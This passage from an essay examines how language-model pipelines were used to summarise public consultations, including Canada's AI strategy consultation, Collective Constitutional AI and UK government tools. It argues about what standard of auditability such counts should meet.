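ISED used SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiments. It also built what it calls a classification pipeline from Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. ISED's report includes text from the pipeline, some of it word for word. The paragraph disclosing this appears twice in a row with slightly different wording, which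 suggests that the final proofreading was not very thorough.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada* (2026) dates the report to 2 February 2026, the same date as ISED's entry for the public responses in the government's open-data catalogue. The responses are in a single spreadsheet under an open licence, but they were easy to miss because the report sends readers to the catalogue's general search page. The law professor Michael Geist wrote that week that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the public's responses, though the legal scholar Teresa Scassa found both. Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that this openness let critics test the summary without long waits for freedom-of-information requests.

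ISED was much less open about the steps in between. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit points out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that ISED didn't disclose its prompts or workflow. In *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost says the classification criteria, thresholds and human review procedure are also missing, and asks why the job needed four models. ISED doesn't say whether the models voted on each response or did different tasks. It also doesn't appear to have published a label table, so outsiders can't look up which theme a response received.

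The report gives precise figures on who took part (22 respondents worked in real estate, for example) but no figure for how many people held any particular view.

ISED's one accuracy figure is hard to interpret. ISED says that human review ensured "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". This could mean that reviewers agreed with nine labels out of ten, or that the pipeline found some category for nine responses out of ten and left the rest unsorted. On the first reading, as many as 6,460 of the 64,600 responses could be mislabeled, and those errors might lean in one direction. ISED doesn't say who judged success or how many responses they read, both of which DSIT disclosed for its test of Consult.

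ISED also received close to 300 letters and policy papers outside the survey. The report summarises only those from businesses, public bodies and non-government organisations, so a compliance audit would need to establish what happened to those from individuals and academics. The report also doesn't describe what "cleaning" the survey responses involved. Outsiders would need a log of exclusions, and a submission list made separately from the pipeline, to find out whether a model had discarded or shortened any responses.

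ISED doesn't appear to have published a hash of the responses before the count either. Participants can look for their own answers in the spreadsheet, but nobody else can confirm that it matches the responses ISED received in October. Publication also reduced participants' privacy. Attard-Frost reports that ISED removed names but left in demographic details, descriptions of people's jobs and employers, and personal stories.

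### Geist's comparison and BetaKit's word count

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist describes testing the part of the report about the task force by uploading all 32 expert reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking each for the main themes and disagreements. He concluded that the expert reports were much blunter than ISED's summary. The experts thought Canada was good at AI research but bad at turning it into products. Some blamed slow government decisions, and some thought grants had protected companies from having to find customers. The experts also disagreed about how much to regulate. In Geist's view, ISED softened all this, presenting hard choices as a balanced list of priorities.

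He has a good case on regulation. ISED reports "widespread support" for safeguards but doesn't mention the experts who feared that broad rules would hold Canadian companies back. He is less convincing on slow government, because ISED does mention bureaucratic obstacles, outdated computer systems and risk-averse purchasing in its summary.

Two chatbots' summaries are weak evidence against the summary produced by four other models. BetaKit provided better evidence by having a reporter read all 348 pages. The resulting article, *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, found that the experts largely agreed about the problems but proposed widely varying solutions. This supports Geist's main complaint, though neither he nor the reporter was examining what the public had said.

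BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* examined the public's responses. The journalists took four themes from ISED's summary and used a text-analysis tool to find common words for each. They edited the lists by hand, then ran a short program to count how often the words appeared. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. By theme, words about economic growth appeared in 35% of entries, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided.

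Anyone with the word lists can repeat a word count exactly. But a word count measures vocabulary, and the same response can mention both growth and harm. BetaKit's words for ethical harms included "ethical" and "privacy", so a respondent who wrote "Canada already leads the world in ethical AI" would count as raising a harm.

People also repeat the words in a question when they answer it. ISED asked in one question how research could stay "ethically grounded", and in another about the "business enabling environment". "Environment" was among the ten most common word families in the responses. If BetaKit's list for environmental harms included that word by itself, some of the 27% were probably writing about tax and red tape.

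ISED's report discusses the adoption of AI by industry and government second because it follows the order of the questionnaire, so the topic's position doesn't show how many people cared about it. BetaKit also wrongly inferred from that position that ISED had exaggerated the importance of productivity.

BetaKit asked the minister's office to comment on its findings and explain how the government's classification weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the public summary and the data file, and said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups. The spokesperson didn't comment on the weighting.

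### Mahajan's audit of the summary

The most ambitious reanalysis tries to measure how well the summary represented each person. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026), a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, examined two of the eight subjects, education and trust in AI. He joined each person's answers on a subject into one text. He removed texts that were very short, in French, nearly identical to others or off the subject, which left 2,496 on education and 2,757 on trust. He then compared the remaining texts with the six sentences ISED's report gives to each subject.

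For the comparison he used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each participant's coverage score is the similarity between their text and whichever sentence of the summary is closest to it:

> *c*(*i*) = the largest value of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) for *j* = 1 to 6

Here *e*ᵢ is the list of numbers for participant *i* and *s*ⱼ is the list for sentence *j*. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. A participant whose text closely matches one sentence gets a high score even if the text is unrelated to the other five.

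Mahajan called participants "excluded" if their scores were more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure the education summary excluded 16.9% of participants and the trust summary 15.3%.

These percentages provide very little information about ISED's summaries, because about 15.9% of any normal distribution is more than one standard deviation below its average. If ISED had written a better summary that raised everyone's score by 0.1, the average and the threshold would also have risen by 0.1, and the same people would count as excluded. Mahajan's figures for other thresholds are also fairly close to those of a normal distribution. At half a standard deviation below the average, he found 31.8% for education and 26.4% for trust, compared with 30.9% for a normal distribution. At two standard deviations, he found 1.6% and 4.6%, compared with 2.3%.

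Mahajan's comparison with random participants could have shown much more. He drew six participants at random, treated their texts as the official summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage, repeating this 2,000 times. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the education summary scored an average of 0.514, compared with 0.565 for the random texts. The trust summary scored 0.533, compared with 0.579. He acknowledged that six random texts would make a useless policy document, but thought that a good summary should at least beat them.

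The comparison was unfair because a participant's text could combine three answers and run to many sentences, which gave it more chances to resemble what other people had written than a single sentence of the summary had. Mahajan seems to have recognised this. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version of his paper, he compares the official summaries with random text of the same length, and the summaries have higher average coverage. Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the embedding model. His current evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that ISED did worse than chance.

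The later abstract also gives the number of people as 2,861. The first version reported 5,253 respondents because the 2,392 people who answered on both subjects were counted twice.

### Who had the low scores

The later abstract still reports that low scores were concentrated among certain kinds of response, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. This pattern is more informative than the totals, because a threshold set at one standard deviation will always put some people below it, but those people need not be critics.

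Mahajan used software to sort the texts into nine groups for education and seven for trust. These are some of the results from the first version:

| Subject | Group | Participants | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
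| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

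On each subject, the three groups with the highest rates contain about 95% of the people below the threshold. Several of these groups are plainly hostile to AI, and the groups with no low scores use the language of policy documents. Mahajan infers that summaries by language models favour views compatible with consensus.

Two rows fit that account badly. Hardly any of the sceptics of AI in education had low scores, but half of the people labelled as wanting transparency and regulation did. ISED's section on trust opens with the claim that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, so either the score or the group's name is probably misleading. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, named the groups based on ten typical texts from each.

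Some of Mahajan's other measures would make almost any summary look bad. He extracted 2,272 key phrases from the education responses and found only 13.2% of them in the summary, while 76.7% of the summary's phrases came from participants. He calls this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression. But even the fairest six-sentence summary would leave out most of those 2,272 phrases, and a high share of phrases taken from participants is desirable.

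Mahajan also reports one sentence that GPT-4o-mini classified as reversing participants' views. ISED wrote that respondents emphasised critical thinking, ethics and interdisciplinary skills "over narrow technical training". According to Mahajan, the participants closest to this sentence wanted the humanities to replace training in AI, not to supplement it. ISED's sentence may understate how strongly those people felt, but it correctly conveys which side they favoured.

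### An audit that also relies on software

Mahajan's audit could fail in the same ways as the pipeline it examines. An OpenAI embedding model produced the main scores. GPT-4o-mini named the groups, classified borderline texts as on or off the subject, and assessed whether the summary had softened people's views. Mahajan ran each judgement five times and discarded sets where the runs disagreed too much, which tests only the model's consistency. Two people labelled 200 responses to calibrate the filter for irrelevant texts, but the paper doesn't describe anyone comparing a participant's text with the summary to decide whether the summary represented it.

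He repeated the scoring with two other embedding models, which gave between 86.1% and 91.1% of participants the same status as the first model did. These percentages are high partly because most people are above the threshold whichever model is used. Agreement about whom to exclude is weaker. If two models each exclude 16% of participants and differ on 13.9%, then 9.05% are below both thresholds, and the second model would include about 43% of the people the first one excluded. With 91.1% agreement, it would include about 28%. The models agreed about which groups fared worst, so the pattern across groups is more reliable than the result for any one person.

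Mahajan acknowledges that similarity can't distinguish leaving someone out from describing their view in more general terms. In his example, "AI will destroy the teaching profession" might become "concerns about job displacement", which is a fair generalisation but gets a mediocre score. He therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate. The next step would be to show readers a random mixture of low-scoring and high-scoring texts, without the scores, and ask whether the summary covers each one. That would take a few days at most, and anyone could do it because the responses are public.

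### Whether anyone found a wrong result

Geist and Mahajan found reasons to dispute ISED's summary, and BetaKit supplied numbers that the summary lacked, but none of this shows that Canada published a wrong outcome. None of them could have caught a wrong majority or ranking, because ISED didn't announce one. Its report says near the end that it summarises the input and doesn't give "a granular view".

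A few sentences in ISED's report come close to being checkable. ISED writes that there was "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa calls this "a rather convenient consensus", because it leaves out the stronger regulation that respondents kept asking for elsewhere in the report. To test ISED's claim, someone would have to decide what counts as a general consensus. If ISED had said that at least two thirds of those who answered on trust wanted independent audits, people could read a random sample of 400 of those answers and estimate the share to within about five percentage points. At the speed of the human labelling in DSIT's test, that would take one reader two to four hours.

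The two most hostile groups that Mahajan identified in the trust responses were fairly small, with 514 members between them, or about 19% of the texts. ISED used one of its six sentences on trust to report that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict rules, which seems a reasonable share of the space for a fifth of the responses. But readers can't tell from the report whether "many" means a fifth or four fifths, and the difference matters a good deal to a minister deciding how cautious to be.

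Canada has a source record that anyone can reread, which is usually the hardest part of software independence to get. But the outcome it reported is too imprecise to be proved wrong. ISED already had labels for all the responses, so it could have fixed this by publishing the number of responses under each theme and the table of labels behind those totals.

### Collective Constitutional AI

AI companies that ask the public about values can avoid some of this trouble by having people vote. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this in 2023 in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a constitution,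 a list of principles that Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow.

Participants voted by pressing a button, so no language model had to interpret their views. The organisers released the statements and the voting data, so anyone can recount the votes. Polis's software still affected the outcome, because it chose which statements to show each participant and grouped people with similar voting patterns so that the organisers could look for statements popular in every group. Others can repeat the grouping from the data, but they can't find out how participants would have voted on statements they weren't shown.

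The human edits are harder to check than the votes. The organisers removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or unworkable, merged similar ones, and reworded the rest to suit Anthropic's training method, in which a model compares two responses. As an invented example, "The AI should admit when it doesn't know" might become "Choose the response that is more honest about uncertainty". This rewording replaces a duty with a comparison between two responses, both of which could be fairly dishonest.

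Anthropic published the finished constitution. To check the drafting, a reader would also need a record that links each principle to the statements behind it and explains every removal and merger. It isn't established whether such a record exists for the whole list. Anthropic later chose to add a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for its commercial model Claude 3, but participants had no way to require this.

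### OpenAI's collective alignment

In August 2025 OpenAI reported on an exercise it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from a range of countries ranked several AI responses to prompts on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed the document in some places where the two differed, and declined or postponed other changes.

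OpenAI released the rankings and written reasons as a dataset, so an outsider can recount how often participants preferred one response to another without trusting OpenAI's software. The comparison with the Model Spec is less secure because OpenAI used a language model to rank the same responses according to that document. If the model misapplied the document, OpenAI could have found a disagreement that wasn't there or missed a real one. People could check this by reading the document and ranking a random sample of the responses themselves.

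The last step was to decide which disagreements justified a change, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have committed to a rule for deciding. Without one, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI made the correct changes. The dataset can therefore show what participants preferred, but not that they set the rules.

It is unclear whether any AI company ran a comparable exercise in 2026.

### The Department for Transport's tool

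Britain's Department for Transport faces the same problem as Canada, since its respondents write in their own words. It built its Consultation Analysis Tool with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, and has used it on responses about a national transport strategy and the rules for booking driving tests. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the tool assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of its models agree. The tool uses Google's Gemini models, which may share more errors than models from several companies would.

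The department's evaluators say that when staff review the themes, the chance of finding all the main ones approaches 100%. The review doesn't cover the labels on individual responses, although staff look into the results when they write their report.

The evaluators also found that the tool mapped responses to themes less accurately for some demographic groups. They suggested that such a gap might arise if the model handles the way some people write poorly. They mention leaving demographic details out of the prompts as a safeguard. This keeps someone's stated age or ethnicity from influencing the model, but it doesn't help if the problem is how the person writes.

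A model that is more accurate for some groups than others can produce a wrong majority, even if it mislabels supporters and opponents at the same rate within each group. In the invented survey about AI refusals, suppose the true count is 4,960 in support and 5,040 opposed. The model mislabels 20% of the answers from 2,000 people who write in an unfamiliar style, and 5% of everyone else's.

| Participants | True support | True oppose | Support labelled oppose | Oppose labelled support |
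|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in the unfamiliar style | 600 | 1,400 | 120 | 280 |
| 8,000 others | 4,360 | 3,640 | 218 | 182 |
| All 10,000 | 4,960 | 5,040 | 338 | 462 |

The reported count would be 5,084 in support and 4,916 opposed, which reverses the true majority. The group whose answers the model reads badly mostly opposes refusal, so most of the model's errors add to the count in support. An organisation that knew about such a gap in accuracy could have people reread all the answers from the affected group and a random sample of the rest.

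### Five systems compared

In the table, "not established" means a record or check may exist but has not been confirmed. "Published" means the public can get it.

| System | Source record | Submission list | Label table | Compliance audit | Means of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI strategy consultation | Published without names; letters sent outside the survey not established | Not established | Not established; no counts for each view | Not established | Anyone can reread the responses, but there is no stated result to replace |
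| Consult | Departments have the responses; publication not established | Not established | Officials can see and edit labels; publication not established | Not established | Officials can edit the output; no promise of a blind recount |
| Department for Transport's tool | The department has the responses; publication not established | Not established | The models map each response to themes; publication not established | Not established | Staff review themes and examine results; a full recount is not established |
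| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes published | Not established | Not needed for votes; a full record of how statements became principles not established | Not established | Anyone can recount the votes; Anthropic decides whether to change principles or retrain |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings and reasons published | Not established | Not needed for rankings; a full record of how they led to changes not established | Not established | Anyone can recount the rankings; OpenAI decides whether to amend the Model Spec |

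## Whether public-opinion counts should be held to this standard

None of the five systems is known to meet the full standard, but that is a failing only if they ought to meet it. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. An organisation owes evidence that a result is correct to the people whom the result binds.
2. Nobody can get that evidence by inspecting a language model.
3. A record that is independent of the model, and that people can reread, can supply it.
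4. The cost of keeping and checking such a record is proportionate to what is at stake.

The first comes from writing about elections and democracy, and the other three rest partly on inferences from voting machines to language models. All four are open to dispute.

### Binding results and advice

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that transparent procedures give the losing side a clear reason to accept defeat. People who watch a majority vote and lose can see why they lost, but if they lose by a language model's verdict, they can't reproduce the steps behind it or rule out that bias or tampering decided the matter.

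Most consultations have no losers in this sense. A minister who reads that 70% of respondents opposed a plan can still lawfully go ahead with it, so it is hard to see why anyone is owed proof of that figure.

British public bodies do have duties to the people they consult, though. Courts judge whether a consultation was fair by the Gunning principles, which require a public body to consult while its plans can still change, explain them properly, allow enough time and conscientiously take the responses into account. In *West Dulwich Action Group v LB Lambeth* (2025), a High Court case about a London council's traffic scheme, the judge accepted that these principles apply even to voluntary consultations. The council's figures showed 67.5% dissatisfaction, but the council wrote in its equality assessment that "a minority" had opposed some part of the scheme. The council explained that people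 had rated parts of the scheme, not the whole, and the judge replied that a majority had still opposed some part of it.

He found the assessment misleading, but the flaws in the consultation did not make it unlawful, because a claimant must show that something went "clearly and radically wrong". According to BBC News' *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful*, the council lost because it had failed to consider a 53-page dossier from a residents' group. A perfect count of responses would not have changed the outcome, since the dossier would have counted as one response among many. When a consultation is only advisory, officials' main duty seems to be to read the arguments, and most respondents could not reasonably demand a fully audited tally.

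The invented survey about AI refusals is different, because the organisation has promised to adopt the majority position. Nobody weighs the 52% against anything else afterwards, so 201 wrong labels would change how the AI system treats everyone who uses it. Lazar and Manuali think democratic values matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the coercive power of the state, and users can often switch to another chatbot. But the organisation told participants that their answers would decide the matter, so it owes them evidence that it kept its promise, even if the stakes are lower than in an election.

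### Opaque models and opaque officials

In a speech published by the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) said that humans, "however well informed", cannot predict the outcome of AI programming. In *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption*, the law firm Jenner & Block describes a gap between what AI systems produce and people's understanding of why, and expects this gap to lead to more legal challenges.

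Nobody can inspect a policy adviser's reasoning either, and advisers sorting the same answers often disagree. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* (2011) records a similar complaint from some American election officials. Voters had long trusted hand-counted paper without any direct assurance that nobody would alter or miscount it, so demanding more of electronic machines looked to these officials like "a double standard of trust". An advisory committee approved the report, which doesn't represent NIST's own policy.

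Lazar and Manuali argue that machines should meet a higher standard than people. A person can answer for their mistakes, and different people's biases will probably cancel out, whereas one model can apply the same bias to vastly more responses. Their point about biases cancelling out is weaker than it seems, because six analysts who share a manager and a codebook may all have the same bias.

It would be simpler to drop the double standard and ask for a record that others can check, whether people or a language model does the counting. Computer scientists in the NIST report defended paper records on similar grounds. They argued that observers can check them without trusting complex technology, and can explain the check to citizens who aren't specialists. They didn't claim that people count better. Winners rarely dispute a result, so the check has to convince the losers and their supporters.

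### A correct count of a bad consultation

An organisation can count every answer correctly and still learn little about public opinion. In the Lambeth case, many of the council's questions asked how it should carry out the traffic scheme, without letting people say whether it should. The judge noted that objectors could use the free-text boxes or a petition, but even a perfect count of the other answers would not have shown how many people wanted the scheme.

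A count can also be accurate but include the wrong participants. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports research on a British consultation about vaping in October 2023. Of 118,756 submissions, 90,835 came from bots, and all but two of those chose the same option opposing restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials removed them and found that 79.6% of the remaining responses supported restrictions. If they had counted every submission, support would have been about 19%, without any software error. A compliance audit should catch bots like these, but it couldn't make the other 27,921 respondents representative of the public, because they had chosen to take part.

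A bad codebook causes a similar problem. The Consultation Institute's *AI and Code Framing*, guidance from a British body that trains and advises people who run consultations, gives the example of a model that groups "traffic concerns" with "road safety". If the codebook combines them, every label can be correct while the report omits that residents wanted a pedestrian crossing and did not object to the traffic.

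These objections narrow the third premise but don't refute it. Election officials have good reason to keep paper ballots even though the ballots can't show that a campaign was fair or that turnout was representative. A source record also makes a bad codebook easier to challenge, because critics can sort the same answers differently, though it can't help with questions that nobody asked. The more serious risk is that an organisation will advertise an "independently verified" result and let readers assume that the whole consultation was sound. The audit report should therefore state plainly that the auditors checked the count but not the questions or how representative the participants were.

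### Cost, privacy and access

According to DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, sorting responses by hand takes British officials 75,000 days a year and costs £20 million, or about £267 a day. At that rate, and at the speed of the human labelling in DSIT's test, having two people read all 10,000 answers to the invented survey would cost roughly £3,600 to £7,100. The audits and any third reader would add to this, but a company setting a policy for its AI system could easily afford the total.

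For a small consultation, the same check would defeat the purpose of using a model. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which a tool cut the time needed to analyse responses to a planning consultation from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. One complete human reading would cancel that saving. If officials instead read a random quarter of the responses at the old speed, they would spend about 4.6 hours and keep three quarters of the saving. The sample would be enough to find common errors, but not to settle a close result.

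Confidential answers add to the cost because the organisation must pay trusted auditors to read them in a secure place. The requirement could also exclude people. Someone who might have answered a web form in two minutes may not bother if they first have to prove who they are, and a code sent by post won't reach a person with no fixed address. The Consultation Institute wants organisations to give people without digital access other ways to take part.

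People who need software to take part present a harder problem, which was central to the American dispute. Many voters who are blind, can't use their hands or can't read are unable to check a paper ballot directly. A machine could read the paper aloud, but then a blind voter has to trust the machine. The working group in the NIST report considered having sighted voters check the audio against the paper, or using a separate off-the-shelf device to read the ballot.

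Respondents to a consultation can check their answers more easily than voters in a polling booth can check their votes, because many can use their own equipment. A blind participant, for example, can check the record with software the organisation didn't supply by having their own screen reader read out the copy the organisation received. Someone who can answer only through the organisation's chatbot can't make this check, so the organisation should keep the recording and offer to have a person read the answer back. Banning dictation or translation software to get a cleaner record would be a mistake, because it would exclude some participants to protect the answers of others.

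### The weaker standards of 2011

The working group was formed because the Election Assistance Commission had asked for alternatives to software independence that didn't require a specific technology. The group failed to agree on one. Every option it found would either require paper records in practice or allow undetectable errors. It therefore set out five choices, including software independence. The other four have rough counterparts in language-model counts.

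One option was to change nothing, and states could have gone on buying paperless machines under the existing guidelines. The group doubted the value of a standard lower than the one most jurisdictions had already set for themselves.

Under independent verification, a voting system would keep two records on independent systems, neither of which had to be paper. The idea came from finance, where two employees must often approve a payment so that neither can steal the money alone. But the two systems may use the same faulty software library, even if their manufacturers never communicate. Similarly, a second language model that checks the first one's labels may share its faults.

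Under "lossy" software independence, the machine would print a paper record for only some voters, whom it chose at random. The group thought this would avoid overt discrimination against disabled voters only by "randomly denying voter verification to everyone else". Auditors could draw statistical conclusions from the sample, but they couldn't choose it, and officials wouldn't have enough paper to correct a wrong result. In a survey, this would be like letting the counting software keep 2,000 of the 10,000 answers and delete the rest. Faulty software could keep the answers it had labelled correctly. The group could think of no reason to prefer the lossy option except perhaps to save paper. A survey organisation would have a better reason, because deleting answers protects privacy.

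Under a hybrid system, each polling place would have paper ballots for most voters and an accessible machine, possibly paperless, for those who needed it. Many disabled voters felt segregated by such arrangements. Officials could have let everyone choose between the two, but if many people had chosen a paperless machine, the state would in effect have abandoned software independence.

Suppose the invented survey uses the hybrid option, and some participants speak to a chatbot that saves only its own write-up of their views. If everything else is correct, support's lead of 400 is safe as long as fewer than 200 of the answers counted as support came through the chatbot. But the organisation could defend the result only on the grounds that the people who needed the chatbot were too few to change it, which would be awkward to tell them.

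### Defending an analysis years later

A judge may examine a consultation long after it has closed. The Consultation Institute's *Can AI Transform Public Consultation Without Losing Trust?* warns that no court has yet tested an AI-assisted consultation. A human analyst can explain their work years later, but by then the provider may have discontinued the model used. The institute asks whether anyone could reproduce the exact version, whether it would give the same output again, and whether a lawyer could cross-examine it. It advises organisations to record the model's version, settings and prompts. Its *Artificial Intelligence has reshaped public engagement and consultation*, from August 2026, adds that the legal tests have not changed but that AI has made it harder to show that a person conscientiously considered the responses. The institute sells training on these subjects, but its questions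 are good.

Most of them matter less if the organisation has kept the source record and the label table, because people can reread the answers after the model has gone. They should do so before the decision if they can. In the Lambeth case, the High Court said that judges should be cautious about evidence produced after a decision, which can't have influenced it. The judge relied on the council's late witness statement only where it clarified or confirmed the existing record. A recount that officials had when they decided would probably carry more weight than the same recount done for the trial. But it would show only that the figures were right, and the council would still have to show that somebody had thought about the responses.

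An organisation is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the model. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes an American ruling from May 2026 on the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. Government staff had asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and adopted its answers. The government argued that the chatbot had only provided context. The court held that the classifications were the government's own, and the saved prompts and answers helped prove unlawful discrimination. The case wasn't about a consultation, but it shows why an organisation might prefer not to keep such records unless a rule requires them.

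The institute's practical advice includes tracing a claim such as "78% prioritise green space" to specific submissions, having a named person sign off the analysis, and checking a random 10% of the model's labels. The fixed percentage is a weak point. In a consultation with 300 responses, 10% is 30, enough to estimate the 78% only to within about 15 points. In the invented survey, 10% is 1,000, still too few to confirm a 52% to 48% result if readers disagree with 15% of the labels. The size of the check should depend on how close the result is.

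### Three possible rules

If a regulator required the full standard for every count, nobody would have to argue about which results are binding, and a council with 300 comments could comply by having someone read them all. But the rule would reward vague summaries, because an organisation could avoid it by publishing no figures, as Canada's government did when it summarised its AI consultation.

The regulator could instead require the full standard only for binding results, but it would need a definition of "binding" that organisations couldn't easily avoid. A result should count as binding if the organisation promised in advance to follow the majority. It should also count if the organisation later cites the majority or ranking as its main reason for a decision, because otherwise it could call a survey advisory and still treat the result as decisive if it liked it.

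The lightest rule would require only a notice that the count doesn't meet the standard. In *AI in Public Consultation*, the Consultation Institute already expects authorities to publish routine statements about their use of AI. DSIT has published its transparency record for Consult, but a general description of a tool doesn't show whether anyone checked a particular count. A useful notice would be attached to the result: "A language model sorted these 10,000 answers. People checked 500 labels, and nobody has recounted the result." Adding this would take almost no effort, but it would warn people who doubt the result without giving them a remedy, and readers may soon ignore it.

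It is probably best to require the full standard for binding results and only disclosure for everything else. An AI company that asks the public for advice but makes its own decision would then need only to disclose how it counted the answers. It would have to meet the full standard before announcing that the public had set the rules. In both cases, organisations should keep the source record long enough to allow a challenge, because answers can't be recounted once they are deleted.
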